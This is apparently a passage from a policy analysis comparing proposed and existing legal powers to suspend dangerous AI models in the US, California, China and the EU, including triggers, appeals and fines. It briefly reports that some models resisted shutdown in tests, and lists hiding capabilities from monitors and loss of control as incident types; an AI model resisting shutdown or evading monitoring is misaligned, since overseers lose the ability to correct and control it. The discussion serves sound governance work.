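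If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the bill would let the secretary order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no such harm, are interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Some models have resisted being shut down in tests, so it is reasonable for the bill to cover interference.

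The bill's main weakness is that it requires an incident to have already occurred. Suppose a developer finds that its hosted model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The model has hidden nothing and is doing what its users ask, so the secretary would probably have no power to stop it until people had died. The jailbreak that worried officials in June would probably not have qualified as an incident either.

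The bill also may not cover the incident that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the July breach began in a test with an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the test was no longer controlled once the agent had reached another company. The agent also used one of OpenAI's released models. Still, it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency. The gap probably exists because the draft was written before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. The draft is dated 13 July, according to the Virtualization & Cloud Review article.

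An order under the bill could take effect quickly, although the text sets no deadline in hours. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but this would not pause the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill puts more emphasis on confirmation than most recalls do, requiring the company to confirm that it had carried out the order and the department to check by audit, inspection or similar means.

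A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year from its model. But a company taking in more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would receive more each day than it paid in fines. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which might deter such a company more.

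The bill's initial definition covers a company only if it offers its technology through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights would apparently fall outside it. When the department updates that definition, it would have to consider how developers make weights available. An order would also require the company to preserve the weights, which investigators could then study.

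### Anthropic's draft and other American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government act before anyone was harmed. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or about a billion dollars in damage. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that orders could also cover models a developer uses only internally. This would close the gap for unreleased models, provided someone recognised the danger in time.

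Anthropic circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk justifying a block would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

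Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The company has an obvious interest in requiring a court's approval, because it lost two models for nearly three weeks to an order that no judge had reviewed. But that experience is also a fair argument for the requirement, since the government's letter gave no details of the threat.

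The critics are right that a court hearing would add delay. But Anthropic's draft is broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in one important way, because it would let a court act on a forecast. In the example of the model that could guide an amateur, the government could go to court as soon as it had good evidence, without waiting for ten people to die.

Several other proposals are less developed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill. He revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November his administration recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's existing law, signed in 2025, relies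 on incident reports, whistleblower protections and civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

On 19 November, three US House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI notes that the summaries of this outline and of California's plan don't specify what evidence would be enough to justify emergency action. Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

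None of these bills had passed by the end of November. Lieu wanted his adopted before the new Congress took over in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if they won. It also describes AI as one of the few policy areas with support in both parties.

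### China's emergency plans

Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. China's guidelines for generative AI services, which followed in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

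The guidelines use the same four phases as China's emergency law for natural disasters: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. These closely resemble the four stages in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme. The guidelines recommend that companies act swiftly but do not legally require them to shut down their models.

Binding power comes from other rules, including China's Interim Measures of 2023, which require many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. Article 21 allows regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if the provider has seriously broken the rules or refuses to correct a violation. Because suspension is a penalty for violations, it may not apply to a model that follows every rule but is still dangerous. In practice, a Chinese company would probably not contest an order on those grounds. The government froze new robotaxi permits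 across the country after one evening's failure in Wuhan.

The measures apply to services for the public in China, so a suspension would leave downloaded copies running there and abroad. This gap is large because many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Zhang and colleagues also consider China's preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. These requirements would strengthen the first two phases but add little to the response after a dangerous release.

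| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | European Commission | Action is necessary and appropriate | No deadline in hours |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Depends on the regulator |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No deadline in hours; an appeal does not pause the order |
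| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order possible on a preliminary finding |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court |

### Quick orders and wrongful ones

A government that can quickly stop an AI model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where a federal judge has found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

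How long a mistaken stop order lasts can matter as much as how easily officials can issue one. Suppose a government receives 20 alarms about widely used models, only one of them is real, and each day without a model costs its users $50 million. If officials act on every alarm and lift each mistaken order after two days, the 19 false alarms cost $1.9 billion. If they first spend two days in a court that always rules correctly, they issue no mistaken orders, but the dangerous model stays in use for two more days. If that adds a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the delay costs $10 billion on average, so acting at once is much better. But if each mistaken order lasts 18 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 did, the false alarms cost $17.1 billion, and going to court first is better.

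The figures are invented, but they support an order that takes effect immediately and expires within days unless a court extends it. The sixty-day emergency orders in US environmental law work similarly, but the first period for an AI model should be much shorter because companies and their customers lose so much each day. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, so a company would have to win its appeal or persuade the department to withdraw the order.

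The bill's requirement to consult two other officials is a weak safeguard, because they can't veto the order and the president can dismiss all three officials. Requiring the agreement of someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge on call, would be a stronger check on political misuse. This would probably delay the order by hours rather than weeks if the judge had clear rules to apply. The written finding in the FRONTIER Act should also help, because a court can test a stated reason more easily than a general appeal to national security.

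Precise triggers make the power to halt a model harder to misuse, but they can also come too late. A threshold of ten deaths, for example, is clear but allows a halt only after ten people have died. A better trigger would be evidence that can exist before anyone is hurt, such as a test in which amateurs using the model complete the difficult steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Officials and developers could agree on the test in advance, which would leave less room for political decisions and disputes when a halt is being considered.

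An order against an open-weight model has to come before release, when a short delay does relatively little harm. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could both be used to block a planned release if the danger was imminent and large enough. The AI Kill Switch Act generally could not, because it requires an incident first. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would be weaker still. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), government evaluators would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. Any danger the evaluators found in an open-weight model after its release would be found too late.
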